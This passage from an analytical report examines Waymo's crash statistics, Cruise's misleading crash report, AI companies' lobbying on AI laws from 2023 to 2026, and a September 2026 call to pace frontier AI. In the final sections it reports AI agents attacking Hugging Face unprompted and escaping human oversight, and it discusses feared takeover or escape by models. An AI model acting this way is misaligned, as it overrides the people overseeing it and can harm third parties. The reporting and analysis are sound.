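| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

These counts include crashes regardless of fault, which partly explains why rear-end crashes improved least. A robotaxi can avoid hitting the car in front but can do little to stop the driver behind from hitting it. The 95 percent figure is based on only three crashes. If the human estimate is exactly right, the true reduction could be from about 85 to 99 percent. Waymo also leaves a crash out of this row until it has the police report, so the latest count could rise.

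### How to build an average driver

Crash rates for human drivers take more work to calculate than those for robotaxis. Waymo's researchers count the vehicles in police-reported crashes in the counties where Waymo operates, and divide by the miles that people drove there. They include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. They give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, since crowded streets have more crashes per mile. For injury crashes, they also add an allowance for unreported ones.

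The allowance for unreported crashes raises the estimated reduction in injury crashes from 74 percent to 82. The government estimates that police never hear of 32 percent of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the reported number for human drivers by 0.68, which raises it by nearly half. The national estimate may not fit Waymo's cities, as the company acknowledges, but no plausible value would eliminate the gap between Waymo and human drivers. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

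Weighting by neighbourhood has a larger effect. Waymo puts the human rate in San Francisco at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), who used the whole urban area including Oakland and made no allowance for unreported crashes, got 1.27. Waymo's approach is reasonable because its cars drove in the dense city and not in the suburbs, but the choice of area can change the benchmark a lot.

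Critics of robotaxis can also go wrong by counting crashes instead of crashed vehicles. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so Americans have 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's crashes with the first figure makes the fleet look far worse than it is.

Time of day may bias the comparison against Waymo. Crash rates are higher late at night, and Waymo does not adjust for the hour. If its cars do a larger share of their driving late at night than human drivers do, humans driving at the same hours would have a higher crash rate than the benchmark.

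Studies must also choose which human drivers to compare robotaxis with. The average includes drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers, and Streetsblog USA (2026) objects that this makes the standard too low. Jonathan Adkins, head of the association of state highway safety offices, makes nearly the opposite complaint in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human*. He says people expect robotaxis to be flawless and quietly accept the deaths that human drivers cause. The average driver is the right comparison for someone asking whether robotaxis make today's streets safer. But a robotaxi mostly replaces a taxi or Uber driver, who works sober and may be better than average. Waymo says that no public data cover such drivers across a wide range of crashes. The unions and ride-hail companies could greatly strengthen their case by helping to produce these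 data.

Weather is the weakest point in Waymo's figures for the cities now arguing about robotaxis. The figures come from Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta, which get little snow, unlike Boston, Minneapolis and Chicago. A union would have a good safety argument if it asked for a winter of supervised driving in those snowier cities, with published results, before any driverless service began there. Waymo could meet that request. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

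Company authorship is a reason for caution, given how far funding has shifted findings elsewhere. But Waymo publishes the list of crashes it counted and the miles behind each rate, so outsiders can recalculate the rates, although they can't verify the mileage. For the difference in injury crashes to disappear, Waymo would have to have driven only about 48 million miles and made up the other 223 million.

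### Why deaths need so many miles

Companies and unions both talk about lives, but the evidence on deaths is much thinner than the evidence on injuries. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND explained why in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans were dying at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a self-driving fleet were exactly that dangerous, the chance of its driving m miles without a death would be

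P(no deaths) = e^(−r × m)

where r is the number of deaths per mile. This chance falls to 5 percent when r × m is about 3, or after 275 million miles. Only then would a perfect record be good evidence that the fleet was safer than people. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years. To estimate the fleet's own death rate to within 20 percent, if it was similar to the human one, they would need 8.8 billion miles and four centuries.

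*Rise of the machines*, by the IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), shows the same problem in Waymo's cities. It covers 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. At the human rate, Waymo would have been in about 74 crashes with a nonfatal injury, but it was in 14. It would have been in only 1.1 fatal crashes, and it was in none. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would also have had no fatal crashes about one time in three.

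On those streets, human drivers are in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, counting every vehicle involved. A fleet would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to pass the 5 percent test. With one fatal crash, it would need 215 million miles, even if somebody else was at fault. Such a crash happened in January 2025, when a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. A fleet with no injury crashes would pass the same test for injury crashes after about 2 million miles.

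So there is strong evidence that Waymo prevents injuries. It is fair to infer that it also prevents deaths, since fatal crashes are mostly more severe versions of the crashes that injure people. But a fleet could be excellent at ordinary intersections and still have a rare, deadly fault that has not come up yet.

### Checks by people outside Waymo

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required reports of crashes involving automated driving since 2021. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact, such as when a car scraped its underside on the way into a parking lot. Human drivers don't call the police about scrapes like that. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and removed those that were off public roads, were not really crashes or happened with the automation off. They judged that a reasonable person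 would or might have reported 159 of the remaining 736 to the police. Of those 159, 64 involved driverless Waymos.

Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 percent below the human rate, with a confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix and 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but Waymo had only two crashes there. Waymo had three crashes involving cyclists, and human drivers would have had two or three, so there were too few to show a difference either way.

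Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but the researchers checked their judgements against police involvement. Police had been involved in 68 percent of the incidents marked "yes", 42 percent of those marked "maybe" and 16 percent of the rest. The researchers also counted every "maybe" against Waymo.

IIHS is not entirely detached, since American car insurers fund it and generally gain from fewer crashes. Two of the study's three authors had helped Waymo staff write a checklist for this kind of research, and Waymo again supplied the mileage data. Still, insurers have no obvious reason to make a robotaxi company look safer than it is, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk.

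*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the mix of crashes rather than their frequency, so it didn't need mileage data. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the ratio of hitting to being hit was about an eighth as high for driverless cars as for human drivers. This can't show how often robotaxis crash, but it is consistent with robotaxis being hit more often than they hit others.

Jang also found that some of the apparent gain in safety comes from empty cars. People were hurt in 66 percent of the comparable human crashes, 28 percent of all the driverless crashes, and 44 percent of the driverless crashes with someone riding in the car. Empty cars account for about two fifths of the gap between the first two figures. A crash that hurts nobody because the car was empty is still a good outcome, but it is weak evidence of better driving.

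An earlier study by Abdel-Aty and Ding is less favourable. It matched crashes by their circumstances and found automated vehicles safer in most situations, but more than five times as likely to crash at dawn or dusk and about twice as likely when turning. The data mixed driverless cars with ordinary cars using driver assistance, so the finding may not apply to robotaxis. Waymo could easily settle the question about dawn and dusk by publishing its miles by time of day.

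None of this evidence applies to other companies. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so no one can know how often its competitors' cars crash. In Milgrom's model, where sellers can withhold information but not lie, customers should assume the worst about those who withhold it. A new operator may have driven too few miles to be worth publishing, but a rule requiring every operator to report mileage would remove the doubt. It would be a good rule even though it might hurt Waymo's rivals and would not hurt Waymo.

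### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over, with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff who briefed regulators the next day knew about the dragging but did not mention it. They tried to play a video that showed it, but a poor connection kept some officials from seeing the whole clip. A written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine, and admitted filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

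Every study above except those based on insurance claims relies on company reports, so the case matters for Waymo's figures too. The crash counts in these reports are more trustworthy than the descriptions, because a company would find it hard to conceal a crash that involved an injured person, a police report and perhaps a lawsuit, but could more easily leave something out of its account. Jang had an AI model read the companies' accounts and decide which vehicle had hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified this from the text in only seven.

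The argument that delay leads to more deaths also leaves out the delays that companies cause themselves, as Cruise did. Teoh and colleagues note that the Uber death and the Cruise crash were each enough to shut down a whole programme. If robotaxis do save lives, a company that deploys them carelessly and then misleads its regulator can delay that benefit more than a union can.

Waymo's worst known failing since then was in Austin, where its cars illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times in the autumn of 2025, by the school district's count. Some of these incidents happened after Waymo had updated the software to prevent them. The company issued a recall that December, and federal investigators opened inquiries. No child was hurt in these incidents, so the crash rate didn't change. The National Transportation Safety Board is separately investigating a Waymo that struck a nine-year-old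 in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

Human drivers pass school buses too, and nobody has good figures on how often they do it per bus encountered. But every Waymo runs much the same software, so one mistake can recur across the fleet until someone fixes it. An update can also introduce a fault that would not have shown up in 271 million miles on earlier versions. This is a reason for regulators to collect data on traffic violations and near misses as well as crashes, but not for permanently requiring a person in every car.

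### Jobs as a reason of their own

The agencies that license vehicles mostly have power over safety and little over employment, so drivers who want to influence them have to talk about safety. Dairy farmers had a similar legal reason to call margarine unwholesome. Wanting to keep a job is a respectable reason to ask a legislature for help, though the R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026) calls the California lawsuit obstructionist. Elected officials often protect workers from sudden losses, and they can do it without deciding that the new technology is dangerous.

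Stating the aim openly would let them see what they would give up for it. If robotaxis took over 10 million miles a year of paid driving in a city, at an average of 15 miles an hour, they would replace about 670,000 hours of work, or some 330 full-time jobs. If the cars did as well as they have elsewhere, the city would have between 12 and 31 fewer injury crashes a year, depending on whether one uses the IIHS rates or Waymo's. If fatal crashes fell in proportion to injuries, which nobody has yet shown, the city would avoid one fatal crash about every five or six years.

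Reasonable people could weigh those numbers differently. But if the stated concern is jobs, a human monitor is an odd remedy, because it keeps a worker in the car but defeats the purpose of making the car driverless. A fee on each driverless ride could fund retraining or replace lost income, and a fleet cap that rises each year would give drivers time to leave the trade. Either policy would let the city keep most of the safety gain without requiring anyone to prove that the cars are dangerous.

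## What AI companies asked for and opposed in AI laws, 2023 to 2026

Anyone who doubts Waymo's claims can compare them with crash reports. The most capable AI models have no comparable public record, but AI companies have sent legislators letters, white papers and draft amendments. These documents are better evidence of what a company wants than its speeches are, because a company can call for regulation in general without committing to any expense, whereas the wording of a bill determines who has to pay.

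### A licence for the most powerful models

In May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could take a licence away. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, proposed licensing or registration for anyone developing or releasing a model above "a crucial threshold of capabilities", but did not say where that threshold should be. Companies would test such models before release, have outsiders test them too, and publish the results.

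Critics quickly warned of regulatory capture. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who testified alongside Altman, said regulation might achieve little except to "keep out the little players", according to The Verge. Econlib argued that OpenAI could use licences to reduce the number of competitors by law instead of by improving its product. Clem Delangue, head of the AI start-up Hugging Face, said licences would concentrate power in a few hands. He had an interest too, since his company distributes other developers' open models.

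The licence would have put little burden on OpenAI at first. Altman told the senators that it need not cover what models could do in 2023, only later systems closer to human abilities. He also said he did not want to slow down small start-ups. A high threshold would have applied to OpenAI before almost anyone else, while a low one could have shut out start-ups. Altman did not specify the threshold, so nobody could tell which of these he was proposing.

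Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, had a better objection to licensing. She feared that companies would meet a few formal requirements, get their licence and escape real liability when their systems failed. That could happen even if every start-up that applied got a licence.

### OpenAI in Brussels

A month after the hearing, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) made public a white paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022. The European Union was then drafting its AI Act, which places strict duties on "high-risk" AI. OpenAI argued that general-purpose models such as GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, were not high-risk in themselves. It also opposed an amendment that would have counted a system as high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work.

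The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 matched what OpenAI wanted on both points. It gave developers of large models a shorter list of duties, such as assessing risks and disclosing whether they had trained on copyrighted material. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now complained that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but rejected legislators' proposal to make them compulsory.

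Some of OpenAI's requests were sensible, and winning changes like these isn't regulatory capture. It wanted to be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a long official assessment, and it thought software for drafting job descriptions should not count as high-risk. OpenAI also didn't strictly contradict itself, since a company can want both licences for future systems and light rules for GPT-3. But it was more willing to accept strict rules for models it had yet to build than for those it was already selling.

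Microsoft and Google had also lobbied in Brussels for the strictest duties to fall on companies that apply a general model to a risky use, not on those that build it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how such a rule can make products less safe. In the paper's model, a developer builds a general system, a specialist firm adapts it (for medical advice, say), and the two share the revenue.

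Suppose customers pay $4 million for each unit of safety in the finished product, the developer and the specialist split this equally, and adding x units costs either company x² million dollars. With no rule, each adds one unit. If a rule makes only the specialist responsible for the product reaching 1.6 units, the developer can choose to add none, because the specialist has to make up the difference.

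| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | $3 million | $3 million |
| Specialist must reach 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | $3.2 million | $0.64 million |
| Developer must reach 1.2 and specialist 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | $3.36 million | $3.36 million |

The weak rule makes the product less safe and raises the developer's profit. Rules for both the developer and the company that applies its model improve safety and raise both companies' profits, because each can rely on the other to do its share. The figures are invented and based on the assumption that customers pay for safety. If the people harmed are not customers, the developer may already have been spending little on safety, so a weak rule would reduce safety less. The final AI Act put duties on both developers and the companies that apply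 their models.

### Rules that are too strict, or too weak

Most experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) feared that capture would lead to weak AI rules, or none. People who accuse AI companies of capture often mean instead that the companies want strict rules to keep out newcomers. The paper draws on 17 interviews held in early 2024 with experts from government, universities and nonprofits, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

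Wei and colleagues list 15 mechanisms of influence, from campaign donations to research funding. The experts they interviewed most often mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies steer officials towards some problems and away from others. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, and direct advocacy such as lobbying in 13.

Only three interviews mentioned companies using rules against competitors, and two of those experts doubted this. One said that developers had not yet turned their models into successful products, which is no longer true. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer suggested a subtler motive, that large companies may want the law to require what they already do so that their competitors have to spend as much.

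Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was already captured. They also named 14 different goals for regulating AI, so it would be hard to meet Carpenter and Moss's requirement that anyone alleging capture first say what the public interest is.

Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, is more worried that powerful organisations will use safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites his reasons for thinking AI is especially prone to this: the technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. These are good reasons to expect capture, but they don't establish its direction, because companies that a regulator relies on for facts can persuade it to drop a useful test as easily as to require a needless licence.

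AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* found 249 cases that fitted patterns of capture in 100 articles from 2023 to 2025. The articles were published around the time of four major political events, so the count doesn't show how common capture is or whether lobbying made any law worse.

### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on models that cost more than $100 million to develop. The bill would have required developers to test for catastrophic risks before release and be able to shut a model down, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California's AI Safety Bill*. It would also have required them to hire outside auditors and allowed the state's attorney general to sue them.

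Google and Meta wrote to Wiener with concerns, and Meta said the bill would make California unfavourable for AI development, ThePrint reported. Many investors and start-ups called the bill an overreach for such a young technology, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says California's Controversial AI Bill Will Hurt Innovation*. Elon Musk supported the bill, although it would probably have covered his own AI company, xAI.

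OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Senator Wiener and supported federal regulation instead. It warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*). The threat of departures was weak, because the bill applied to companies doing business in California wherever they were based. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision, and that the bill only asked companies to carry out safety evaluations they had already promised (Senator Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, 2024).

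The claim that the bill would hurt start-ups directly was also weak, since very few start-ups could spend $100 million on a model. A better argument was that start-ups that build on other companies' models would lose a cheap supplier if Meta stopped publishing its models' weights to avoid being sued. But this depended on how Meta chose to respond to the bill, and Meta had a reason to exaggerate the harm.

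Anthropic, an AI developer that presents itself as unusually concerned with safety, at first said it would support the bill only if the legislature amended it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, Anthropic wanted changes that included removing a proposed state agency for frontier models, criminal penalties, identity checks on large cloud customers, and fines for violations that caused neither harm nor an imminent risk of it. The Center's political arm co-sponsored the bill, so the newsletter is not a neutral source.

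Legislators dropped the agency and the criminal penalties and limited the attorney general's power to act before harm occurred, but kept the identity checks. Anthropic (2024) then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain of this.

The limit on enforcement before harm occurs was probably the most important of these changes. Fines after a disaster deter a company only up to what it can pay. A company worth $20 billion that causes $200 billion of damage can pay at most a tenth of that, so it has too little reason to prevent the accident. But fining a company before anything has gone wrong requires a regulator to judge whether its precautions are good enough, and in 2024 there were few agreed standards for that. Anthropic may have been sincerely concerned about this, but the change also reduced its legal risk.

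Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Legislators responded by asking for less. The next state bills focused on transparency and moved away from liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). California enacted Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December.

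| Law or bill | Who it covers | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, strictest rules for general-purpose models | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations | Test for and reduce serious risks, report incidents | Law since 2024 |
| SB 1047, as passed | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, at a cost above $100 million | Safety plan, ability to shut down, outside audits | Vetoed in 2024 |
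| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Law since 2025 |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Signed in 2025 |

New York's legislature had passed a tougher version of the RAISE Act, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It would also have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. After heavy lobbying by the industry, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of revenue for any company that the main duties cover.

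This could be what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, if the stronger version would have served the public better. But Hochul also had a legitimate reason to bring the law close to California's, because doing so made it cheaper to comply with both.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked him to treat companies as compliant if they had accepted certain European or federal arrangements. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already published safety frameworks, so the law required little new of them and put more pressure on companies that had published less. This fits the former staffer's theory, though making careless competitors catch up is also an ordinary purpose of safety regulation.

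The revenue threshold protects small companies from the cost of complying, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's model is. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars and sells nothing would be exempt from most of the duties, even if its model were as capable as OpenAI's. A threshold based on computing power tracks the danger more closely, though developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing.

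### David Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025, two weeks after SB 53 became law, White House AI adviser and venture capitalist David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue under $500 million. He added that Anthropic sold its models to tens of thousands of start-ups and would gain nothing by harming them.

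Amodei's first point is strong, because SB 53 barely affected start-ups and so could not have won Anthropic many customers from them. Anthropic was also much smaller than Google and Meta, so a fixed compliance cost took a larger share of its revenue. Sacks's attempt to blame Anthropic for the state bills is even less convincing, since Anthropic withheld its support from SB 1047 until legislators weakened the bill.

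Anthropic did have something to gain from warning about AI, because it sells mostly to businesses, many of which want a careful supplier, and the warnings draw attention to its reputation for caution. This is a reason to discount its warnings somewhat, but it doesn't show that SB 53 was against the public interest. By Sacks's own reasoning, we should also discount his accusation, because he belonged to an administration that wanted to stop the states from regulating AI, and his venture firm had invested in technology companies.

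### The patchwork of state laws

OpenAI's 2024 letter asked for federal policy in place of "a patchwork of state laws", as quoted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI exec says California's AI safety bill might slow progress*. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. A Senate committee then rewrote the ban so that states had to comply if they wanted certain broadband funds, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

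Different definitions and deadlines in fifty states would be a burden for AI companies, and a large state such as California can end up setting policy for people who can't vote there. But the burden depends on how much the laws differ. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the frontier laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois, which all center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. A company that has written a framework for one state can reuse most of it in the others. The argument against a patchwork of state laws is stronger for rules about particular uses, since Illinois forbids AI therapy while Utah lets software renew prescriptions, though these differences also let researchers compare results.

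The argument also supports a federal law only if that law adequately replaces the state rules, which the 2025 ban did not do. A company worried only about duplication could have asked Congress to copy SB 53.

A more serious attempt came in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call reported that its main duties applied to developers with revenue above $500 million. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft exempted developers with revenue under $50 million altogether, whereas the California and New York laws put some duties on frontier developers of any size. In that respect, the draft was more lenient toward start-ups than the state laws.

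According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft could have displaced all three state frontier laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. Large developers would have gained the most from overriding those laws, because they would have faced one regulator instead of several.

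### The race with China

In May 2025 Altman told senators that America needed regulation that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) contrasted this with his request for licences two years earlier. OpenAI had also warned the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States in AI by 2030. The argument is that if China might win, domestic safety rules are themselves a danger.

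Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, rejects three assumptions behind this argument: that a lead in AI lasts, that regulation slows development substantially, and that the country is safer if it skips the rules. Against the first, he points out that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months.

That figure supports his case less than he thinks. A lead of only a few months can be lost to a delay of the same length, so a short lead can make speed more valuable. Also, much of the research he cites on whether regulation slows innovation is about environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to AI.

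His second point is more persuasive when applied to a particular law. If complying with SB 53 occupied 1% of a developer's staff and slowed its work in proportion, a year's progress would take about four days longer. The China argument is therefore weak against a duty to publish a document and report accidents, and much stronger against a long pause that only American companies observe, though companies have used it against both.

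Whether the third assumption holds depends on the hazard. A lead could help the United States defend itself against Chinese cyberattacks, but it would be little help if an American model escaped its developer's control, and hurrying could make an escape more likely.

### Money in the 2026 elections

The companies and their investors also tried to influence who would write the laws. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investor Joe Lonsdale. It supported a single national framework for AI in place of state laws. Meta separately set aside about $65 million for state elections.

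On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supported candidates who favoured AI safeguards. The group hoped to raise $50 million to $75 million in total. One of the largest developers was therefore funding the safety side, so the contest was not simply between industry and safety campaigners.

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The group ran advertisements attacking his past job at Palantir, a software company that works for the immigration authorities, although Lonsdale had co-founded Palantir. Groups on both sides often campaign on whatever moves voters, so their advertisements are little help in judging the merits of AI laws.

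The industry's groups did poorly in November and the pro-safety groups did well, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). AI seemed to decide votes only in some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and either side's spending on AI probably contributed little to that result.

### Three federal proposals

OpenAI's position had changed again by September 2026, when it asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model would have to pass before release, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was the company most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate. This makes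 its 2024 preference for federal law look more sincere than it did when Congress had no comparable bill close to passing.

A coalition of safety and consumer groups wrote to the Senate in the same month, after a summer in which AI agents had escaped human oversight. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition also asked for independent audits, but insisted that the government, not the companies, set the safety standards and that states remain free to go further. Both sides now accepted outside testing, and increasingly disagreed about who would decide what counted as passing.

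Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that were before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of these bills. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July to turn part of their draft into a bill, and it would require audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Government-licensed auditors would look for safety problems, and a developer that broke the rules could pay $1 million per violation. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that the audits could expose trade secrets, as Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported. Confidentiality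 rules, which financial auditors already accept, could limit that risk, so it is a poor reason to have no audits.

In September, before Trahan revised the bill, CBS News reported OpenAI's support for it in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Anthropic circulated its own draft, which Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Even Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards.

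The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow. Developers have more to lose from these measures than from audits, because the damages they might owe aren't fixed in advance and a limit on growth could erase the leading companies' advantage. Most of the bill's measures would take effect after 18 months.

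Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, similar to the licence Altman proposed in 2023. It would now apply to models that OpenAI is about to sell, so the company would give up much more by supporting it than it did through Altman's testimony.

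## The September 2026 call by AI company heads to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, asked the whole industry, including his own company, to slow down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI's abilities were growing so fast that safety work might not keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI supported him. Critics immediately asked what they stood to gain.

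Amodei gave two reasons for writing when he did. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, in July a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face without being asked to. The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group that behaved as badly could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

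He also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023, when an open letter called for one. In his view, models then were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out an attack, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he thought an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

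The essay proposes three steps. First, each company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's to check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with help from their governments, on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

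Only the first step committed Anthropic immediately. It lets outsiders see how fast the company is advancing but doesn't set a pace. Amodei also wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. The essay called for slower progress, but Anthropic did not promise to slow down by any particular amount unless others did too.

Altman, too, did not mention any limit on training when he endorsed the call. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes his reply, in which he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI.

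The Trump administration and some investors opposed a slowdown. On 29 September the president met the heads of the large AI companies at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and self-policing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed voluntary safety commitments that day, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Amodei later said that these commitments included steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and he praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report incidents. The administration was therefore willing to let outsiders monitor the companies, but did not want the companies to slow down.

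### Why a company might want a slower race

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. It had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown would protect its lead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may have been trying to reassure other companies, which would be unlikely to join a plan that ruined them, but a company in the lead would also want to keep its advantage. Karpf is willing to accept that Amodei's concern is genuine, but still thinks that nobody should rely on the industry to restrain itself.

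The journalist David Dayen and the writer Cory Doctorow suspect that the companies want relief from ruinous spending. Suppose two companies each spend $50 billion a year on training and divide the customers equally. If both cut to $20 billion, each saves $30 billion and keeps the same share of customers. If only one cuts, it may lose customers worth more than it saves. Both would therefore welcome an agreement to cut together, however safe or dangerous their models are.

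The companies may also have a simpler commercial reason to slow down. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that spending billions on a race to build the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. A bank that has just tested its software with one model might prefer a cheaper, more reliable version of that model to a more powerful replacement.

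In *What Regulatory Capture Actually Looks Like*, the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that a pause does not fit the description of regulatory capture. Captured rules usually handicap newcomers and leave the incumbent free to sell, he argues, as the American truck limits did for the railroads, whereas a pause also stops the incumbent from improving its own product. This is a good reply to people who treat every request for regulation as an attempt to shut out start-ups. But companies can still profit from a pause that covers everyone, just as cartel members profit by agreeing to produce less. Tabarrok's argument therefore weakens the charge of capture but not the explanation based on spending.

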